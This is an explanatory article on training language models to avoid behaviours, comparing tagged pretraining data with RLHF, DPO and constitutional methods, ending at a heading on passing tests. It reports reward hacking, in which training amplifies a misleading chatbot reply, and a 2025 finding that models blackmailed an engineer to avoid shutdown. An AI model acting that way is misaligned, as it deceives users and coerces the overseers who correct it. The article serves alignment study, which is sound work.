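# Training language models to avoid behaviours: labelled data compared with reward-model optimisation

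## How a language model picks up behaviours, and where training can change them

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Chat assistants are language models that have been trained further. Their developers usually want them to avoid certain behaviours, such as insulting people, deceiving them, giving out private addresses or writing bad code. Developers can score what the model writes and adjust the model towards higher scores. They can also mark bad behaviour in the training text, then ask only for unmarked text when the model is used. A third approach is to remove, rewrite or add passages in the training text.

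### Next-token prediction

Training begins from random weights. At each position in each training text the model puts out its probabilities, and an optimiser shifts the weights a little so that the token that really came next gets more of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

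where $x$ is a text from the corpus $D$, $x_t$ is its $t$-th token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The logarithm makes confident mistakes expensive. A model that gave the true token a probability of 0.5 loses about 0.7; one that gave it 0.01 loses about 4.6.

The formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. If a forum post contains an insult, the insult is the correct prediction at that position, and training adjusts the weights to make it more likely. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and low-quality or buggy code among the things models pick up this way. For example, a model given sloppy code in its prompt will probably continue with more of it, even if the user wants good code, because sloppy code tends to follow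 sloppy code in the training data.

So the behaviour depends on the context as well as on the corpus. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put this in a small formula. Suppose the corpus mixes two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and nobody tells the model which one it is reading. Its prediction is then a blend:

$$P(\text{next token}) = w\,P_{\text{Wiki}}(\text{next token}) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{Reddit}}(\text{next token})$$

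Here $P_{\text{Wiki}}$ and $P_{\text{Reddit}}$ are the predictions the model would make if given the source, and $w$ is the probability it assigns to the source being Wikipedia. Because $w$ depends entirely on the preceding text, whoever writes that text controls it, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. If the two sources are honest and dishonest speakers instead of websites, the same reasoning roughly explains why a model trained mostly on honest text may still lie when the prompt reads like the start of a lie. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that this picture is simplified, but it makes the purpose of tagging training text easy to see. A tag sets $w$ directly, so the model no longer has to infer the source from the text.

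### The stages of training

Developers train language models in stages that differ in their data and in what they train the model to do. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published the data for every stage.

**Pretraining** is the first stage and by far the largest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used about 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub. The model is trained only to predict that text. Most of its knowledge comes from this stage, as do most of the voices it can imitate, including unpleasant ones.

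**Midtraining** keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. For Olmo 3 it meant another 100 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning, with enough ordinary web text to stop the model drifting too far from what it had learned. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and its meaning still varies. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the cooldown at the end of pretraining. Two studies that report a midtraining result may therefore have intervened at different points in training.

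**Supervised fine-tuning** also trains the model to imitate text, but the text is an assistant's answers. The data are prompts paired with example answers, and only the answer tokens count towards the objective. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.3 million prompts for their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, roughly 90,000 of them from safety datasets. Other language models wrote many of the answers.

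Many developers then add a round of preference tuning, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. This can improve a model even when training it to imitate the better answers makes it worse. In one of the Olmo experiments, the team trained a fine-tuned 7B model further on answers from a strong model, and its average across ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with bad ones from a much smaller model and trained on the comparison, the average rose to 72.9. They suspect that the strong model's answers were no better than what the 7B model had already seen, so it had nothing left to gain by copying them, but it could still learn from the difference between good and bad answers.

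**Reinforcement learning** (RL) comes last. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. Much current RL avoids learned scorers where possible, and instead checks a mathematical answer against the known solution or runs code against tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, explains that every prompt the developers used had a programmatic check, so they never needed a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". No such check exists for whether a reply is deceitful or cruel, so a model has to score behaviours of that sort. Olmo's open-ended chat prompts were handled this way, with a language model scoring each reply between 0 and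 1.

The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the token counts for Olmo 3 as 5.93 trillion in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining (including the long-document stage) and 45 billion in all later stages, or 0.7% of the total. Castillo and colleagues criticise standard practice for leaving alignment to the final 1% of tokens. Token counts slightly understate post-training's share of the work, since it took about nine of the 56 days spent training the 32B Olmo reasoning model, partly because the team ran each post-training stage several times. A short stage can also change behaviour substantially. That model's average on safety benchmarks was 64.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 68.8 after RL, and it reached 83.6 when the team extended RL from 750 steps to 2,300. Token counts don't show how deep such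 a change goes or how well it lasts.

### Classifiers and their errors

Every method here needs a classifier, a program that takes a text and returns a score for some property, because there is far too much text for people to read and separate good from bad themselves. The classifier can be simple. Korbak and colleagues used a neural network for toxicity, a mixture of pattern matching and name recognition for personal data, and an ordinary style checker for Python code.

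Minder and colleagues used a safety classifier to score some 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and treated any document at or above a threshold of 3 as harmful. This flagged 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the training budget. The 5.5% is the share flagged, not the share that was harmful, because some flagged text is innocent (a false positive) and some harmful text scores below the threshold (a miss). Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

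The base rate, meaning how common the behaviour is in the text, matters as much as the threshold. If the behaviour is rare, harmless documents can outnumber harmful ones by so much that even a classifier with a low error rate flags more harmless documents than harmful ones.

The amount of text scored at once also matters. Korbak and colleagues used a toxicity classifier trained on short online comments, so they split their documents into sentences before scoring them. They scored Python code line by line, though they acknowledged that whether a line breaks the style guide can depend on the lines above it. Missing context is a much bigger problem when scoring text for deceit, because a lie often looks like any other sentence unless you know what the speaker knew.

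### One verdict, four uses

Take an invented passage of three sentences:

> The agent showed the couple round the house. "The roof is sound," he said, though he had seen the leak that morning. They signed on Friday.

Suppose a deceit classifier scores the sentences 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, and the threshold is 0.5. A developer can use those scores in any of the ways listed below. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues compared the first three on models with 124 million parameters, which are very small by today's standards.

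**Delete.** The developer drops text that scores badly and trains on the rest. What gets dropped again depends on the unit being scored. Korbak and colleagues averaged the scores over a document and dropped the document if the average was too poor. Our passage averages 0.33, so it would stay under a cut-off of 0.5, including the lie. A stricter rule based on the worst sentence would remove the whole passage, including two harmless sentences about a house sale. Some kind of deletion is already routine, mostly for quality. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left after applying rule-based filters and removing duplicates.

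**Tagging** keeps the whole passage but puts a control token before each sentence, marking them good, bad and good in turn. The model trains on the tagged text by ordinary next-token prediction and learns what tends to follow each token. At run time the developer supplies the good token. This method is called conditional training. In the earlier formula, it fixes $w$ so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the prompt.

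Training can also keep every sentence but give some more weight than others. Reward-weighted regression, one of the methods in the 2023 comparison, multiplies each sentence's log-probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ makes differences in reward matter more. If $R$ is minus the deceit score and $\beta$ is 0.5, the lie gets a weight of 0.16 and its neighbouring sentences get 0.90 and 0.94, so the model still learns the lie, but less strongly. A related method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of the bad tokens. Developers also weight text by quality. In one example curve from the Olmo report, the bottom 40% of documents are removed and the top 5% appear seven times, which combines deletion with weighting.

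**Reward.** The developer gives the model part of the passage, such as its first sentence, and has it write four continuations instead of training it to imitate the passage. The classifier scores their deceit at 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the reward is one minus the score, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.5. The RL method behind Olmo 3 adjusts the probability of each continuation based on its reward minus the group's mean, which here gives −0.4, −0.3, +0.3 and +0.4. The first two continuations become less likely and the last two more likely.

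Now suppose the fourth continuation was also a lie, but a smoother one that the classifier missed. Of the four, training pushes its probability up most strongly. If the same lie had been in a tagged corpus, it would have been given the good token by mistake, and the model would have learned that such lies appear under the good token about as often as they did in the data. That is bad, but the model's own behaviour would not make the error more common.

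### Offline and online learning

Learning is offline when the texts are fixed before training starts, as in deletion, tagging and weighting. It is online when the model learns from outputs it produces during training, so each change to the model's weights also changes the outputs the scorer receives next.

The team behind Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, used both offline and online rounds in one pipeline. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline round of DPO in which 24 other models answered a set of prompts and a judge model scored the answers. The best and worst answers to each prompt went into a fixed set of about 246,000 pairs. In the online round, the model being trained wrote its own answers instead, eight or twelve for each prompt in a batch. A judge scored them, the best and worst formed a pair, and the team updated the weights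 before the next batch. The 8B model received only the online round. The same recipe made the 70B model's answers short and brittle, so for that model the team ran the offline round first.

Critics of RL rely mostly on this distinction between training on a model's own outputs and training on fixed text. The essay *The Best Way to Align an LLM* argues that a learner rated on its own outputs is in effect searching for places where the rater is too generous, and will exploit any flaw it can find. Training on fixed text involves no such search, so the rater has to be right only about the texts in the set, and the model ends up roughly as good as its data. If 99% of the corpus is good and 1% is bad, the essay expects behaviour in about that proportion. This expectation is based on the form of the objective, not on a measurement, and it holds only for situations like those in the training data.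 An obvious objection is that fixed text contains other people's lies, so if a model has developed a way of misleading users that nobody wrote down, only its own outputs will reveal it.

Whether training is online is separate from whether it is RL. Reward-weighted regression, for example, is an RL algorithm that works offline. The last training stage of the 8B Apertus model is online but uses no numerical reward. The model writes an answer, a judge comments on how the answer could better follow the project's charter, and the model then trains towards the probabilities it would have given that answer if it had seen the comments.

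### What the disagreement is about

Supporters of reward optimisation argue that a model should train on its own scored outputs, because those outputs show how it actually fails. Supporters of tagging argue that a model should train on labelled examples of bad behaviour, so that it can recognise the behaviour but avoid it when the developer specifies the label for text without it. Others prefer to change the training data by removing harmful text, rewriting it, or adding examples of the behaviour they want.

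Four questions divide them:

- Does learning from labels escape reward hacking, that is, high scores won by exploiting errors in the reward?
- Does the model really tie the behaviour to the tag, and does the control hold when someone tries to break it?
- Which behaviours can a classifier label well enough to be of use?
- Does the labelling have to start with pretraining, or will a later stage do?

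## The case for optimising against a reward model

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. RLHF turns these comparisons into a score, then trains the language model to write answers that score higher.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used the method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

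The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. To fit that number to the rankings, the developer needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two scores:

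$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If the reward model puts the preferred answer 3 points ahead, it loses 0.05. If it puts it 3 points behind, it loses 3.05.

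Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes nothing in either formula, so the score has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0. The lack of a natural zero matters if the aim is to stop a behaviour, because when both answers in a pair contain a lie, the contractor still has to prefer one, and the comparison doesn't record that both were unacceptable.

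### What the training maximises

In the last step the model answers prompts that have no human labels (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and an RL algorithm adjusts the weights. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

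where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The KL divergence measures how much more probable the new model's answers are under the new model than under the old one. It is zero when the two models agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to put all the probability on whichever output scores highest. This would be true even with a perfect reward, so it is a separate problem from reward hacking. For example, a model asked for a story about a frog would always write the same one, even though many others would be good. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model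 is accurate.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. For a given prompt, substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective turns it into

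$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

An invented example shows what $\beta$ does. Suppose the house-buying couple ask an estate agent's chatbot about the roof, and the chatbot has information about the leak. It can give three answers, and the last three columns show the probability of each answer at the optimum.

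| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The roof is sound." | 60% | 0 | 46% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| "You could ask a surveyor." | 35% | 0.5 | 44% | 44% | 5% |
| "It leaked this morning." | 5% | 1 | 10% | 46% | 95% |

Training barely changes the model when $\beta$ is large, and the lie remains its most likely answer. When $\beta$ is small, the model nearly always gives the candid answer, up from one time in twenty before training. The probability of the lie stays above zero for any positive $\beta$. For an absolute ban, Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe a different target, which gives every forbidden output a probability of zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A developer can train towards that target, or get the same effect at run time by discarding forbidden outputs and sampling again.

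Real training only approximates the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit KL penalty often differs little from stopping once the model has moved a set distance. Raising $\beta$ also doesn't fully prevent side effects. InstructGPT lost some ability on standard language tests during RL, and when Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to prevent this, the reward fell a lot and scores on two of the tests never fully recovered. Mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the updates worked better.

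### The same objective without a reward model

DPO, the pairwise method that both the Olmo and Apertus teams used, comes from rearranging the formula for the optimum. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the language model itself into the reward model's loss:

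$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer doesn't have to train a second network or sample answers during training. DPO keeps the KL penalty, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as implicit in the comparison with $\pi_0$. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF and did as well or better at summaries and single-turn dialogue.

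Basic DPO does not learn online, so it corrects only the mistakes that appear in its fixed set of preference pairs. The Apertus team used online rounds to address this.

### Written principles in place of harm labels

The comparisons need not come from people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless in two stages, using about ten principles written in ordinary English and no human labels for harm.

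In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The developers then ask the model to criticise its answer against a principle and rewrite it. In the rewritten answer, the model refuses and explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. After several rounds with randomly chosen principles, the developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers.

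The second stage used RLHF, but a language model replaced people in judging answers to harmful prompts. The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the language model picked the one that better fit a principle. The team combined these choices with human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on all of them, and ran RL against it.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting models to those trained on human harm labels. The test somewhat favoured the new method, because the workers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the contractors who produced the older labels had often rewarded evasion. But this partly reflects an advantage of the method, since the researchers had noticed the fault in their labels and could fix it by writing down what they wanted.

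Anthropic has since changed the method considerably. Its January 2026 constitution explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, whereas the earlier one listed separate principles. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude still uses the principles to critique and revise its responses during training.

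### Automatic checks and rubrics

Much RL on mathematics and code replaces the reward model with an automatic check, which supplies $r$ in the same objective. For behaviours that no program can check, researchers have tried using a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, to break a vague judgement into smaller ones.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write a rubric and another to use it to decide which of two answers is better. Both models are rewarded when the decision matches a recorded preference, so the method still needs preference data, but the rubric makes the judgement easier to inspect.

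*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead checks the grader automatically. Medium-sized language models often mishandle long grading instructions, so the researchers had several frontier models apply the rubric to each answer and kept the median credit for each criterion. They then trained a smaller grader with RL, rewarding it for matching those credits and for producing valid output. A program can check whether the grader agrees with the frontier models, but not whether the frontier models were right.

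### Why train on the model's own answers?

Supporters of reward optimisation point out that imitation reproduces behaviours in the proportions found in the training data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception, but it shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Similarly, they argue that a model should understand common programming mistakes but write code like the rare good programmer. A reward lets the developer select from what the model knows, and $\beta$ limits how far the selection can depart from the original proportions.

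Optimising against a reward model also penalises the mistakes the model actually makes. If the model tends to invent details when summarising a document, it will do so during training, and the invented details will lower its score. InstructGPT made up information on such tasks 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Part of that gain probably came from the contractors' example answers, which the original GPT-3 was not trained on. The developer can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers, fitting a new reward model and training again, although most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons came from the earlier, fine-tuned models.

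Supporters expect RL to produce behaviour that existing text doesn't contain, because nobody has to find or write an example of the ideal answer. A person or a reward model only has to recognise a better answer when the model produces one. After enough small improvements, the model may be writing answers unlike any in its training data. InstructGPT offers mild support for this. Over 96% of its fine-tuning prompts were in English, yet it could write a story in French when asked in French, whereas GPT-3 responded to the same request with more writing prompts. The researchers chose that example by hand and did not measure how often the model succeeded at such requests.

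The formula for the optimum limits the claim because it multiplies starting probabilities. An answer that starts at zero stays there, and one that starts at one in a trillion will probably never appear in training to be rewarded. RL can make rare behaviour common, but only if the model produces it during training. Bai and colleagues give this as the main reason for their first stage, because fine-tuning on rewritten answers reduces the need for exploration during RL. So the method usually depends on some imitation beforehand to make the wanted behaviour likely enough to appear.

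Which behaviours reward-model optimisation covers also depends on the training prompts. Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude 4's failures largely to gaps in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations. In the test, Claude was acting on its own with access to tools, and nothing in its training had elicited that kind of mistake for a grader to score.

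The remedy for this failure supports RL as strongly as the failure counts against it. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to existing chat prompts with harmful requests, leaving the requests unchanged. Although the model never needed the tools, mixing these prompts into RL made it improve faster on tests of blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour. In a separate experiment, a model that had received only generic fine-tuning also became better behaved during RL on harmlessness prompts.

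### Judging the whole answer

A reward usually applies to a complete answer, which supporters regard as a strength. Suppose a buyer asks an estate agent's chatbot about a roof that leaks, and it replies that the tiles are original and that the previous owners never complained. If both statements are true, a classifier that scores sentences one at a time has nothing to flag, but a person who knows about the leak and reads the whole exchange can see that the reply misleads. Evasion is also hard to detect sentence by sentence, because an assistant can politely change the subject at every awkward question without writing a sentence that is bad on its own.

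The contractors who assessed InstructGPT could judge whether an answer kept to a limit the user had set or was appropriate for a customer assistant. Both judgements depend on the prompt and the full reply. Ouyang and colleagues also had contractors mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because, even with both, this required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

A single score for a long answer is also imprecise. If a reply contains nine good paragraphs and one lie, the score by itself doesn't locate the lie, and the model has to learn which part mattered from many other examples. Tagging individual sentences would locate the lie, provided that the classifier detected it.

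### Changing the policy, and the bill

Developers change their minds about what a model should refuse. With RLHF, they can collect new comparisons, refit the reward model and train again from the same pretrained model. Written principles make this quicker because a language model can produce the new comparisons from the amended principles. One of the motives Bai and colleagues list is being able to change the objective without collecting new human labels.

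InstructGPT's RL run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day). Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, about sixty times as much. That ratio is from 2022, and the gap has probably narrowed, given that post-training took about a sixth of the training time for the 32B Olmo reasoning model. Repeating post-training still takes far less computing than training again from scratch.

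The results from InstructGPT explain why developers adopted the method so quickly. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The results were weaker for avoiding a particular behaviour. InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that request, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be. This is because the team had told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when the user wanted something harmful, and the model learned to do the same.

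Reward optimisation is still used on the largest models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* for Claude Opus 5 (August 2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among its text data. This doesn't prove that RL is effective, because Anthropic combines it with fine-tuning and with synthetic documents about how Claude should behave, and Kutasov and colleagues found that all three reduce misbehaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues, who argue for better documents and examples, still call these "not a replacement for good RL training".

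### How good are the judges?

Human judgement is expensive, and people disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. To save money, the team usually had only one contractor label each comparison. The reward models correctly predicted a contractor's choice 72.4% of the time if they had trained on that contractor's labels and 69.6% of the time if they hadn't, so they were about as accurate as another contractor would have been. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite agreement rates between researchers and contractors of 77% in one earlier project and 63% in another.

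Random disagreement between labellers tends to average out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but training will reproduce a bias they share. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful questions, and the resulting assistant could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of a conversation. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately, and listed factors such as the size and weight of the cannonball.

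Supporters of AI graders reply that principles are cheaper than labels and easier to examine, since anyone can read and dispute a page of rules but nobody can work out what tens of thousands of private judgements add up to. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tested graders on 438 pairs of answers and found that large language models that reasoned step by step were approaching the performance of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. They expected models above 52 billion parameters to catch up. They also warned that automating the judgement could obscure how decisions are made.

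Published rules still leave a lot for the grader to decide. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two kinds of judge that apply the same rubric to agents repairing damage they have caused. A language model has to infer from its pretraining how much each criterion matters in a given situation, while a reward model fitted to human choices learns the weights from those choices. This may be one reason human raters are still used. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, the company still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

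A reward model that works in one setting may not work in another. Kutasov and colleagues tried two ways of selecting, from a large set of transcripts, examples of Claude behaving well when tempted to blackmail or sabotage someone. Training on examples picked by a language model with specific instructions reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Training on examples picked by the reward model that Anthropic was then using for RLHF reduced it even less. They believe that this reward model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at judging what counted as good behaviour in those situations.

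## Reward hacking and the attempts to contain it

A reward model that predicts human choices about 70% of the time is wrong fairly often, and RL amplifies the effect of its mistakes. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. As overrated answers become more common, the reward model misjudges a larger share of the text it grades. This is reward hacking, and it can happen even if the language model has no information about how the reward works.

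The house buyers' question about the roof can show the effect in numbers. Suppose the estate agent's chatbot has a fourth possible reply, that the tiles are original and no previous owner complained. Both statements are true, but the reply hides the leak. It deserves a score of 0, and the reward model gives it 1, the same as the candid answer. The starting probabilities are now 40% for "The roof is sound" (score 0), 35% for "You could ask a surveyor" (0.5), 20% for the misleading reply and 5% for the candid one. The formula for the optimum then gives:

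| KL price | Misleading reply | Candid reply | Average score given | Average score deserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 0.425 | 0.225 |
| β = 1 | 33% | 8% | 0.584 | 0.256 |
| β = 0.5 | 46% | 12% | 0.726 | 0.264 |
| β = 0.25 | 66% | 16% | 0.898 | 0.242 |
| β = 0.1 | 79% | 20% | 0.995 | 0.203 |

The reward model's score keeps rising, while the score the answers deserve rises slightly and then falls below its starting value. At first, training mostly removes the blunt lie, which the reward model scores correctly. It then removes the suggestion to ask a surveyor, which was a reasonable answer, and four fifths of the probability this frees goes to the misleading reply. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model in the last row was the best.

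### Measuring overoptimisation

Plotting this curve for a real model requires the deserved score at many points in training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of the pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to score its answers.

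They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing any weights. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

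with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ is how much true quality the model gains per unit of distance, and $b$ is how fast the proxy's errors eat into the gain. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, so it was a real prediction. The RL formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$ and can't be right very close to the start.

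Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and disappears at twice that distance, $d = a/b$. For RL, the gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and disappears at about 2.7 times that distance. RL therefore has a wider margin for error in terms of distance, but it also moves much further to achieve the same improvement. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

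Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their errors did less damage. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The size of the language model made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true quality peaked at nearly the same distance.

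Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected true score of an answer with proxy score $s$ is then

$$s \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy score is real, so the true score still rises whenever the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the true score to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when the extra text is padding.

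The experiment left out two problems. Human labels can differ from what people want, but here the labels were correct by definition. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far it is safe to optimise with a given amount of preference data. They proved that under simplifying assumptions (each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality), the average gain over the starting model is at most

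$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, further optimisation has nothing to draw on except the proxy's errors. Each further unit of KL divergence requires about 2.7 times as much data. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by less than 40%.

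They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable true score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. The gold standard was again a model, and they used the proxies to select or reweight finished answers, not to train a language model on the scores.

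DPO can also be over-optimised, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven settings of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat those in the dataset. Quality again rose and then fell with distance from the starting model, and the RL formula above fitted the results well. With a loose constraint, models often did best after seeing a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model declined most, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the other two methods.

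The DPO runs' own statistics also did not predict the decline. A model's accuracy at ranking pairs of answers was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries, and correcting for length did not prevent the decline.

### Passing the tests without solving the problem

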